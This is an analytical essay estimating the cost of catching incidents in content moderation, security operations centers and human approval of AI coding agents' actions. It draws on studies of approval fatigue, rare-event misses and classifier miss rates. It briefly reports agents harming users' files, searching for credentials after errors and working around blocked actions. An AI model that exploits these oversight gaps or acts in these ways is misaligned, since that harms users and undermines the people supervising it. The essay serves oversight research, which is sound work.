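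Some Meta employees say quality has suffered. One insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*). In November employees made similar complaints to the Guardian, which described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Staff also said that the systems handle nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get wrong decisions reversed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta rejected the criticism and repeated its 13% and 10% figures.

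Both sides could be right. Moderation can improve on average while getting worse in some languages, and employees who see the worst cases may not notice the improvement elsewhere. They also have reasons to dislike a change that is costing their colleagues their jobs. But the complaint about reversals matters if oversight is measured by corrected errors, because a company that makes appeals harder reinstates fewer posts, and its moderation then looks more accurate than it is. TikTok's reinstatements fell by more than a quarter between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the totals alone don't show whether its decisions improved or fewer appeals succeeded.

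### People and models on the same videos

Company totals don't show the costs of people and models separately. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi, Levi and colleagues at Zefr, a brand safety company, measured both on the same 1,500 videos. Zefr helps advertisers keep their ads away from content they consider unsuitable. The videos were in a dozen languages and came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. There were 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which advertisers of alcohol, for example, need to avoid. In all, 823 videos were risky and 677 were safe.

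Professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video. Six AI models received the same minute, either as video or as still frames with a transcript, along with the title, description and thumbnail. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single yes put the video in the risky group. The cost of human review is the time spent multiplied by the hourly wage, and the cost of model review is the price of the computing.

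The first three columns of figures below come from the paper. The fourth is recall multiplied by the 823 risky videos, and the last is the cost divided by that number. For the human reviewers, this gives 0.97 × 823 ≈ 798 videos caught, at $974 / 798 ≈ $1.22 per video.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Total cost | Risky videos found | Cost per true detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | $974 | 798 | $1.22 |
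| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | $56 | 807 | $0.07 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | $28 | 782 | $0.04 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | $28 | 790 | $0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | $25 | 700 | $0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | $419 | 683 | $0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | $459 | 708 | $0.65 |

Based on unrounded figures, a detection by human reviewers costs 34 times as much as one by Flash-Lite. GPT-4o cost 17 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, mostly for processing images, but found slightly fewer risky videos. It did worst on death, injury and military conflict, missing more than a third of those videos.

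The human scores may be slightly too high, because the answer key was the reviewers' own labels, after a senior colleague had checked a sample and corrected mistakes. In one case, all six models correctly flagged a video about a fictional serial killer, while the human reviewer's label was wrong until the senior colleague corrected it. A human mistake that nobody checked would have counted against any model that labeled the video correctly.

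Still, many of the models' errors were real and rather basic. Every model classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with "grass dealer", a video about a lawn care company. The Gemini models classed a video about sex toys as children's content. The models also did worse in languages other than English, a problem Meta's employees also complain about.

These scores and prices date from early 2025 and are not a guide to buying a monitor today, because newer models have since superseded all six. In Meta's 2026 tests, models made fewer mistakes than people and detected more violations, which suggests that the accuracy gap may have closed or reversed for some kinds of content. The study is useful because it reports precision, recall and cost together, so readers can work out what happens when violations are rarer.

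### The same reviewers when 1% of videos are risky

In the study, 55% of the videos were risky, but the share is far lower on a real platform. TikTok, for example, removed about 0.4% of the videos published in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose a platform has 100,000 videos, of which 1%, or 1,000, are risky. The company would not want to remove videos based only on a model that flags many safe ones, so people check every flagged video. This is a simple case of staged monitoring, in which a cheap monitor passes only suspicious items to a more expensive one.

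The study's false positive rates might apply to the new mix of videos, but its precision figures do not. Flash-Lite caught 782 risky videos with a precision of 0.87, so it flagged 782 / 0.87 ≈ 899 videos. About 117 of those were safe, out of 677 safe videos in the study, which gives a false positive rate of 17.3%. The same calculation gives 9.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.4% for the human reviewers.

Reviewing a video costs about 65 cents with a person ($974 / 1,500) and about 1.9 cents with Flash-Lite ($28 / 1,500). People working alone therefore cost about $64,933 for 100,000 videos and find 970 of the 1,000 risky ones, or about $67 per risky video found.

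With Flash-Lite going first, the calculation has a few more steps:

1. Running the model on all 100,000 videos costs $1,867.
2. It flags 950 of the 1,000 risky videos and 17.3% of the 99,000 safe ones, which is 17,084. That makes 18,034 alerts, and only about 1 in 19 is right.
3. People check all 18,034 at 65 cents each, for $11,710.
4. They recognize 97% of the 950 risky videos, or about 922.
5. The whole bill is $13,577, and dividing it by 922 gives about $15 per catch.

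Having people check the model's alerts therefore shrinks its cost advantage over human review alone from 34-fold to about 4.5-fold. The model itself costs the same, but reviewers spend most of their time on its false alarms, and their work makes up 86% of the total cost. If nobody checked the alerts, Flash-Lite would be 34 times cheaper than human review per risky video found, at about $2, but the platform would remove 17,084 harmless videos along with the 950 risky ones.

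False alarms also affect which model costs less per detection. Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini cost almost the same per detection in the original test. Here GPT-4o-mini costs about $10 per detection, a third less than Flash-Lite, because its lower false positive rate leaves people only 9,745 alerts to check. But it catches fewer risky videos, 825 compared with Flash-Lite's 922.

At a false positive rate of 2.4%, people reviewing every video would wrongly flag about 2,400 safe ones. Only 29% of their flags would be right, compared with 98% in the study. If Flash-Lite screened the videos first, people would see far fewer safe ones and wrongly flag about 400, so 69% of their flags would be right. This optimistically assumes that people are no more likely to err on the videos the model wrongly flagged than on others.

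The $15 estimate could be too high because Zefr's safe videos probably resembled the risky ones more than a typical upload does. A model that mislabels lawn care as drug dealing may still label a cat video correctly, so its false positive rate on a real platform could be well below 17%. At 1%, each catch would cost only about $3.40. But the estimate could instead be too low, because the study's costs leave out the engineers who maintain the system and the managers who train reviewers.

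At these prices, platforms can't afford to have people review everything. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica. At 65 cents each, human review would cost about $27 billion a quarter, more than 50 times TikTok's entire trust and safety budget of about $500 million. Even Flash-Lite at its 2025 price would cost nearly $800 million. A platform of that size needs cheaper methods for most videos, such as the keyword lists and copy detection that TikTok describes in its California filing.

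### From videos to agents

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, but the dollar figures do not, partly because harmful videos are much more common than harmful agent actions. TikTok removes about one video in 224, while OpenAI's monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 10,000 coding trajectories. If only 1 video in 10,000 were risky, human review alone would cost about $6,700 per risky video caught, and Flash-Lite combined with human review would cost about $1,400. Human review alone would still cost about five times as much, because almost all the money in both cases already goes to checking harmless videos.

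Agent transcripts also take much longer to judge than a minute of video. A reviewer can usually recognize a beer advertisement in seconds, but deciding whether an agent had permission to delete a database may mean reading hours of its work and asking the user. Assuming that each item takes 20 times as long to review and that the model's price rises by the same factor, each catch would cost about $134,000 with human review and $28,000 with the model if 1 in 10,000 items were an incident.

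Platforms also get free help from their users. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed nearly a million videos only after someone had reported them. People whose videos TikTok wrongly removed have a reason to appeal, which reveals some of its false positives. The victims of an agent's mistake may never learn of it, and the Philadelphia police heard of the false murder tip only because Anthropic told them. A company that monitors agents therefore has to pay people to check samples of unflagged work for incidents its monitoring missed. It also has to look for wrongly blocked actions, because a blocked agent usually tries another way instead of appealing.

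## What security operations centers pay to find an attack

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for intruders. Its work resembles agent oversight more than content moderation does, because real attacks are much rarer than bad videos and an analyst often has to piece together a series of actions to recognize an attack.

Sensors on laptops, servers and network connections raise alerts, and a central system stores them so analysts can search for related activity. A first-level analyst then closes each alert or escalates it to a more experienced investigator. Closing is riskier because a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

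### One attack, from sensor to confirmation

Few organizations let outsiders study their alerts. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, which has a nine-person SOC, is an exception. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) matched four years of NCSA's network alerts with its reports on successful attacks.

At 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password. The break-in raised no alert. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files and began using the server to scan outside machines, which set off the first alert. By 7:11, when an analyst noticed and cut the server off, the attack had produced 1,101 alerts. About an hour later, outside security vendors confirmed that one of the files was malicious. The same attacker had scanned the network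 on five days about a month earlier, and those scans had raised five alerts.

The reports record clock times but not the hours people worked, so pricing these steps requires some assumptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* puts median pay in the United States at $62.11 an hour in May 2025. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts wages at 70.1% of private employers' spending on compensation, so the full cost is about $89 an hour. The bureau doesn't report pay by SOC level, so the table uses the cutoff for the lowest-paid tenth of analysts ($75,090 a year) for the first look, the median for the investigation and the cutoff for the highest-paid tenth ($199,850) for the confirmation.

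| Step | Time | Full cost per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor raises an alert | Seconds | None | Almost nothing |
| First analyst looks at it | 10 minutes | $51.50 | $8.58 |
| Investigator gathers evidence | 75 minutes | $88.60 | $110.75 |
| Senior analyst confirms the attack | 8 hours | $137.06 | $1,096 |

The 10 minutes come from an illustration in SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper. The 75 minutes are the average in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by another vendor, Prophet Security. The eight hours are a guess. The table leaves out incident response, such as NCSA's investigations after an attack, which lasted 53 days on average.

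### Alert volumes and triage times

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) is the newest large survey from an organization that doesn't sell monitoring tools. It covers 444 security professionals but gives no alert volumes or triage times, so it is of little help in estimating the cost of finding an attack. In the survey, the number of incidents handled was the most common SOC metric for the tenth year in a row and also the top metric for setting budgets. Crowley objects that a rising count could mean either better detection or more attacks.

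The remaining figures come from vendors, who profit when customers feel overwhelmed. A Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security professionals, which Techzine summarizes, found 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 the year before, and 63% went unaddressed. *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey that the vendor Crogl commissioned. The average organization in that survey had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them, and it investigated 37% of the alerts.

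These volumes are not obviously inflated. NCSA's network sensor alone raised about 25,000 alerts a day in 2020–2022. Software automatically blocked the sources of some of these, which left about 13,800 a day.

The triage times are harder to believe. In the Ponemon survey, seven people investigate about 1,600 alerts a day. If all seven spent eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have about two minutes for each alert. At 75 minutes per alert, they would finish only about 45 a day. "Investigate" must mean different things in the two surveys, and most alerts counted as investigated are probably looked at only briefly.

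### The base-rate fallacy

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a small office network to explain why false alarms are so hard to avoid in computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is.

Axelsson's network produces 1,000,000 log records a day, including 20 from two intrusions that each leave traces in 10 records. Suppose a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless records. It then raises about 10 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 20 of 30, or about two in three. If it finds only 70% of the intrusion records, precision falls only to 58%, or 14 of 24 alarms.

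One person might manage to check 100 false alarms a day. But with at most two real intrusions alongside them, only about 2% of the alarms would be right, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that people lose faith in an alarm when only about half of its warnings are false. Axelsson acknowledged having no such experiments from computer security.

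Axelsson's assumption of two intrusions a day includes failed attempts. NCSA recorded only 11 successful attacks in four years, so if a SOC counts only successes, an alarm is much less likely to be a real intrusion than in Axelsson's example.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. The title comes from an analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The researchers asked what analysts meant by this and found that most of these alarms were technically correct. Analysts distinguish a false alarm, where no security event happened, from a benign trigger, where the sensor correctly detected something the organization has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will produce constant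 benign triggers at a company that knowingly runs old software.

Some detection rules are bad. One customer sells a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, and every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command for deleting data. In another case, analysts spent time on a lot of strange network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

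The distinction affects costs because a more accurate sensor won't get rid of benign triggers, which analysts can recognize only if they know what the organization permits. Yang and colleagues classed at least 49% of NCSA's alerts in 2020–2022 as benign triggers. About 2.7 million came from outside testers whom the center had engaged to probe its defenses. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented.

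Another 27% of the alerts were for failed attacks. Precision is above 27% if a center counts those as catches, but only 0.01% (1,114 of 14.4 million alerts) if it counts only successful attacks. Even 0.01% overstates how well the sensor did, because the 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, with 1,101 of them from the database break-in.

### The cost per confirmed attack

Suppose a SOC confirms 10 attacks and spends $500,000 on sensors and software each year (both figures are invented). Each attack produces one alert after merging. An entry-level analyst looks at every alert and escalates one in 20, including every real attack, and nobody makes mistakes. At the times and wages given above, triage costs an average of $14.12 per alert. Only precision varies in the table.

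| Share of alerts that are real | Alerts per year | Tools per attack | Triage per attack | Confirmation | Cost per confirmed attack | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $1,400 | $1,100 | $52,500 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $50,000 | $14,100 | $1,100 | $65,200 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | $50,000 | $141,200 | $1,100 | $192,300 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,412,100 | $1,100 | $1,463,200 | 97% |

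Labor is the main cost only when precision is poor, but it usually is. The alerts in the 1-in-10,000 row would take about 11 analysts to handle, close to the 10 full-time staff of the typical center in SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025). The last row has about 2,700 alerts a day, slightly fewer than the vendor surveys report, and would take about 110 analysts.

No ordinary company hires 110 analysts, so centers leave alerts unread. If the center in the last row examined a random 37% of its alerts, its triage bill would fall from $14.1 million to $5.2 million, but it would catch only 3.7 attacks a year instead of 10. The triage cost per caught attack would stay the same, and the total cost per caught attack would rise slightly because the cost of the tools would be spread over fewer catches. Skipping alerts lowers the cost per catch only if analysts can identify and skip the alerts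 that are less likely to be attacks.

The result also depends heavily on triage time. If 1 in 10,000 alerts were a real attack and analysts at median pay spent 75 minutes investigating every alert, labor would cost about $1.1 million per attack.

As a rough check, NCSA's nine analysts would cost about $6.6 million over four years at 2025 median pay. The network sensor flagged seven of the 11 successful attacks, and users and other parties reported the other four. That comes to nearly $950,000 per flagged attack, excluding the cost of tools. This overstates the cost of triage because the team also did other work, but it suggests that six-figure costs per attack are realistic.

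### How much AI triage saves

Four in five respondents to Crowley's survey use AI tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of the SOC's work. Much of the evidence on savings comes from companies that sell such tools. In Prophet Security's survey, respondents who use AI reported that it cut investigation time by about a third on average. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a controlled study that the Cloud Security Alliance ran with Dropzone AI, compared analysts with and without Dropzone's product on simulated alerts. Those with it finished 45% to 61% faster.

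The study's advertised gains also include 22% to 29% higher accuracy in identifying which actions an alert required, according to Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page. Overall accuracy rose less, from 86% to 97% in one scenario and from 81% to 85% in the other, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). A randomized trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot also found gains in speed and accuracy. However, the research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that Microsoft evaluated its own product and that the trial was unblinded.

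If these savings are real, they lower the cost in the 1-in-10,000 row from $192,300 to between $106,000 (61% faster) and $145,000 (a third faster), not counting the price of the AI. A company could save more by letting AI close most alerts without human review, provided the AI rarely closes an alert about a real attack.

Small tests can make sorting alerts look easier than it is. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98% of 100 alerts in one test and 97% of 35 in another, but the second set contained only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one.

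Early results from a larger academic test were less encouraging. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and let the agents search the surrounding logs. They tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning. The agents missed at least 40% of the attack alerts with every method, and 70% with the worst.

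The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one method, they dismissed 99% of attack alerts when their searches returned nothing, compared with 30% when they returned something. Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Each alert cost 11 cents and took 13 seconds to process.

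In the 1-in-10,000 row, AIDA could replace the first analyst at a cost of $10,900 per 100,000 alerts. At the error rates in the test, it would pass on 9.7 of the 10 real attacks and about 1,170 false alerts, which would cost $131,000 in investigators' time to check. The cost per confirmed attack would fall to about $67,000, roughly a third of the original figure. People would still account for over 90% of the triage bill, and only about one in 120 of the alerts they saw would be real.

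That estimate is probably optimistic, because the attack alerts in the test were unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA. AIDA did nearly as well in a second scenario, but 6% of the alerts there were attacks, which is hundreds of times the share at NCSA.

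Human analysts are also an imperfect standard. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own center. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification.

### From networks to agents

Agent monitoring has the same basic problem as a SOC, in that the events are rare and the reviewers are tired. The retailer Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector months before its 2013 data breach. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the detector raised an alarm and analysts in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Detection also depends on when people work. More of the attacks on NCSA began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. Agents that work through the night will create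 the same delay in discovery unless someone is on duty.

A company monitoring its own agents has better information than a SOC. NCSA's network sensor detected the scanning that followed the database break-in but not the break-in itself, and an intruder with a stolen password looks much like a researcher logging in from abroad. An agent's operator can often read every command the agent ran and the instructions it received. That should help the operator identify many false alarms, though not always quickly.

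The operator can also pause an agent. SOCs are wary of automatic responses because a false alarm could shut down a legitimate business system, and Target's staff had switched off their detector's automatic malware deletion. But pausing one agent on a false alarm usually just delays a task. In the NCSA case, the attacker had nearly three and a half hours between the first alert and the analyst's response. An agent paused at the first alert can do no further damage before someone arrives in the morning, so the company may not need to pay for a night shift.

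## The price of human approval for agent actions

Under per-action approval, an agent stops before any action that could cause damage and asks its user to allow or refuse it. Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files until August 2026, when auto mode's classifier began to take over approvals on most subscription plans.

When a user must approve an agent's actions, the user is the monitor and each refusal is an alert. The user usually knows at once whether a refusal was justified, so nearly all the cost comes from examining actions and almost none from triage.

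Users often have little information when they approve an agent's action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

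### Seconds, wages and interruptions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) timed people with no professional software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. One group of 34 had to allow or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions. Their decisions took an average of 142 seconds per person, or about 8 seconds per prompt. At $60 an hour, each prompt costs 13 cents. Developers who see the same few commands all day are probably faster, and at 5 seconds a prompt would cost 8 cents.

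The interruption from an approval prompt may well cost more than the time spent clicking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of using a fast agent. Another called reading every request exhausting. The agent also sits idle if it needs approval while its user is at lunch. The 25% rise in completed code changes among auto mode users may partly reflect time saved by avoiding these interruptions and waits.

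Cutting the number of prompts does not reduce review time proportionally. For another group in Yan's study, an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions itself and passed the other 10 to the participant. People spent 120 seconds, only 16% less than the first group, probably because the remaining actions were the doubtful ones.

### The test with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with an agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

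Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but the study's design is a bigger worry. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose company's live database is at risk might read more carefully, and would also know which commands make sense in that project. In other ways, the task should have been easier than real work, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to be careful, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than an agent's plausible-looking mistake. It is hard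 to tell whether the 13.6% is too high or too low for real work.

Anthropic makes the product that did best in its own comparison. The main comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured false alarms separately and found that they were rare. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the result about people easy to believe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden malicious instructions.

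Yan, an independent researcher, got a much better result from people. The group that judged every action refused 60% of those that went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and about 6% of those the task required. However, 7 of the 18 actions in this test were out of bounds, the prompts described them in plain English, and the session was too short for people to get bored. People can evidently do this job when bad actions are common and easy to understand, but in coding, bad actions are uncommon and hard to understand.

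### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which gave the figure as 93% in an earlier post. Many people may click without reading, as Anthropic infers from the high rate, but the rate is weak evidence for this. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only that one would approve 99.99%. Users refuse about 300 in 10,000, so nearly all their refusals would be about something other than danger, such as an approach they dislike.

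The number of people who opt out of permission requests is better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third admitted becoming less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

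Switching off approval prompts lowers recall without lowering the cost per catch, as skipping alerts at random does. If a quarter of incidents happen in sessions with prompts off and users refuse 13.6% of the rest, approval catches about 10% of all incidents.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on Anthropic's scales for severity and explicit requests. Serious harm (7 or more out of 10) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

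These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose, hypothetically, that there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. If they had instead flagged 3,000 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones, serious harm would have occurred in 189 manual sessions and 24 automated ones. Users also choose their mode, and someone working on a live database may keep the prompts on because the work is risky. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is weak evidence without the flagging rates.

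### Why attention fails when incidents are rare

Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a target in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The researchers proposed that people give up searching sooner after seeing many pictures without a target.

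Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated the effect and then largely removed it. Twenty people looked for tools in pictures of toys, fruit and other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 10% of the rare tools. Many people had apparently seen the tool but had already pressed the usual "no tool" key out of habit.

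Users can't take back an approval, because the command runs as soon as they click. A delay of a few seconds with a cancel button might let them stop some harmful commands they approved by mistake, but it would also delay every harmless command. It wouldn't help users who never read the command.

Later research supports the basic effect but suggests that laboratory studies may exaggerate it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably decline. The shift was not reliably smaller among radiologists and airport screeners than among novices. It was larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. Small studies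 with dramatic results also appeared more likely to get published.

Boredom may explain much of why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses.

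Agent incidents are probably much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments, which typically had targets in 2% to 5% of pictures. The closest evidence comes from a mobile game in which players search luggage for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the underlying paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the detection rate falls roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. An agent incident rate of one in 10,000 would be one-fifteenth of even that 0.15%.

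However, judging a command differs from searching a picture, so the effect may not carry over fully. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback. When one category became rare, people started putting more borderline items into it. Developers also get no explicit feedback on approvals, although a long run of commands that cause no trouble must be reassuring. Anthropic's testers could have got worse because danger was rare or because they had clicked so often. The study can't separate the two, since every tester saw exactly one dangerous command.

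Asking reviewers to check more actions can make a system less safe if the reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily less reliable. When this reviewer judges all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. When a filter sends the reviewer only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, including those the filter wrongly allows. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and even the reviewers in the paper's agreement test were AI models playing different characters. Assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also generous, because Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands while still fresh.

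### The price per caught incident

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is for an action that would be an incident. A user who takes 5 seconds per prompt and whose time costs $60 an hour spends about 13.9 hours on 10,000 prompts, or $833. If the user has a 13.6% chance of refusing the dangerous action, the cost per caught incident is $833 / 0.136, or about $6,100. If the chance is 5%, the cost is about $16,700.

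The recall figures in the table come from Anthropic's test, and the 8 seconds (7.9 before rounding) comes from Yan's test. The wage, the 5 seconds, the incident rate and the 30 seconds of lost concentration per prompt are assumptions.

| Recall | 5 seconds per prompt | 8 seconds per prompt | 5 seconds plus 30 of lost concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | $4,900 | $7,700 | $34,300 |
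| 13.6% (all testers) | $6,100 | $9,700 | $42,900 |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | $16,700 | $26,300 | $116,700 |

The table leaves out the cost of wrong refusals and of agents waiting for approval. It is also based on the probably optimistic assumption that people are as good at spotting one dangerous command in 10,000 as they were at spotting one in a single test session.

Even if users stop 13.6% of incidents, they answer about 74,000 approval prompts for each one they stop, and they miss more than six others. Answering those prompts takes about 100 hours of paid staff time, which a company with a few hundred developers could spend in a day.

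Slower reading could lower the cost per catch. At 15 seconds per prompt, reviewing 10,000 prompts would cost $2,500, and the cost per catch would fall below $6,100 if recall rose above 41%. But probably no one could keep this up for thousands of harmless prompts.

### Where people do better

Agents would use human attention better by asking for approval less often. Suppose only one action in ten could do serious harm, and the agent asked only about those. One prompt in 1,000 would then be an incident, and the cost per caught incident at 13.6% recall would fall from $6,100 to about $610. Recall might also rise, since 77% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they check more carefully when the request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This works only if the agent's software can identify risky actions.

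People also seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users who reject plans that often are probably reading them, though most of the rejected plans were surely not dangerous, and a plan gives users more to disagree with.

Suppose a plan covers 50 actions and takes two minutes to read. At one incident per 10,000 actions, one plan in 200 leads to an incident, and reading 200 plans costs $400. Plan review would be cheaper per catch than per-action approval if it stopped more than about 6.5% of incidents. If it stopped 40%, each catch would cost $1,000. But many incidents never appear in a plan. An agent that starts searching for credentials after a login error probably had no such step in its plan.

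In Yan's study, letting users replace many small decisions with a few rules set in advance worked badly. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions through prompts. They approved so many of these prompts that their rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who judged every action.

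Reviewing finished work gives people more time and context, and the results are mixed. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers checked code written by an agent. Some of the code contained an error that the automatic tests didn't catch. The programmers fixed 28% of these errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners fixed 17%, but these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

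The time programmers spent on a task was a much better indicator of whether they had caught the hidden error than their confidence was. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. In 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is of little use. Their alertness also faded fast. They caught half of the hidden errors right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 in 11 when one correct task came in between.

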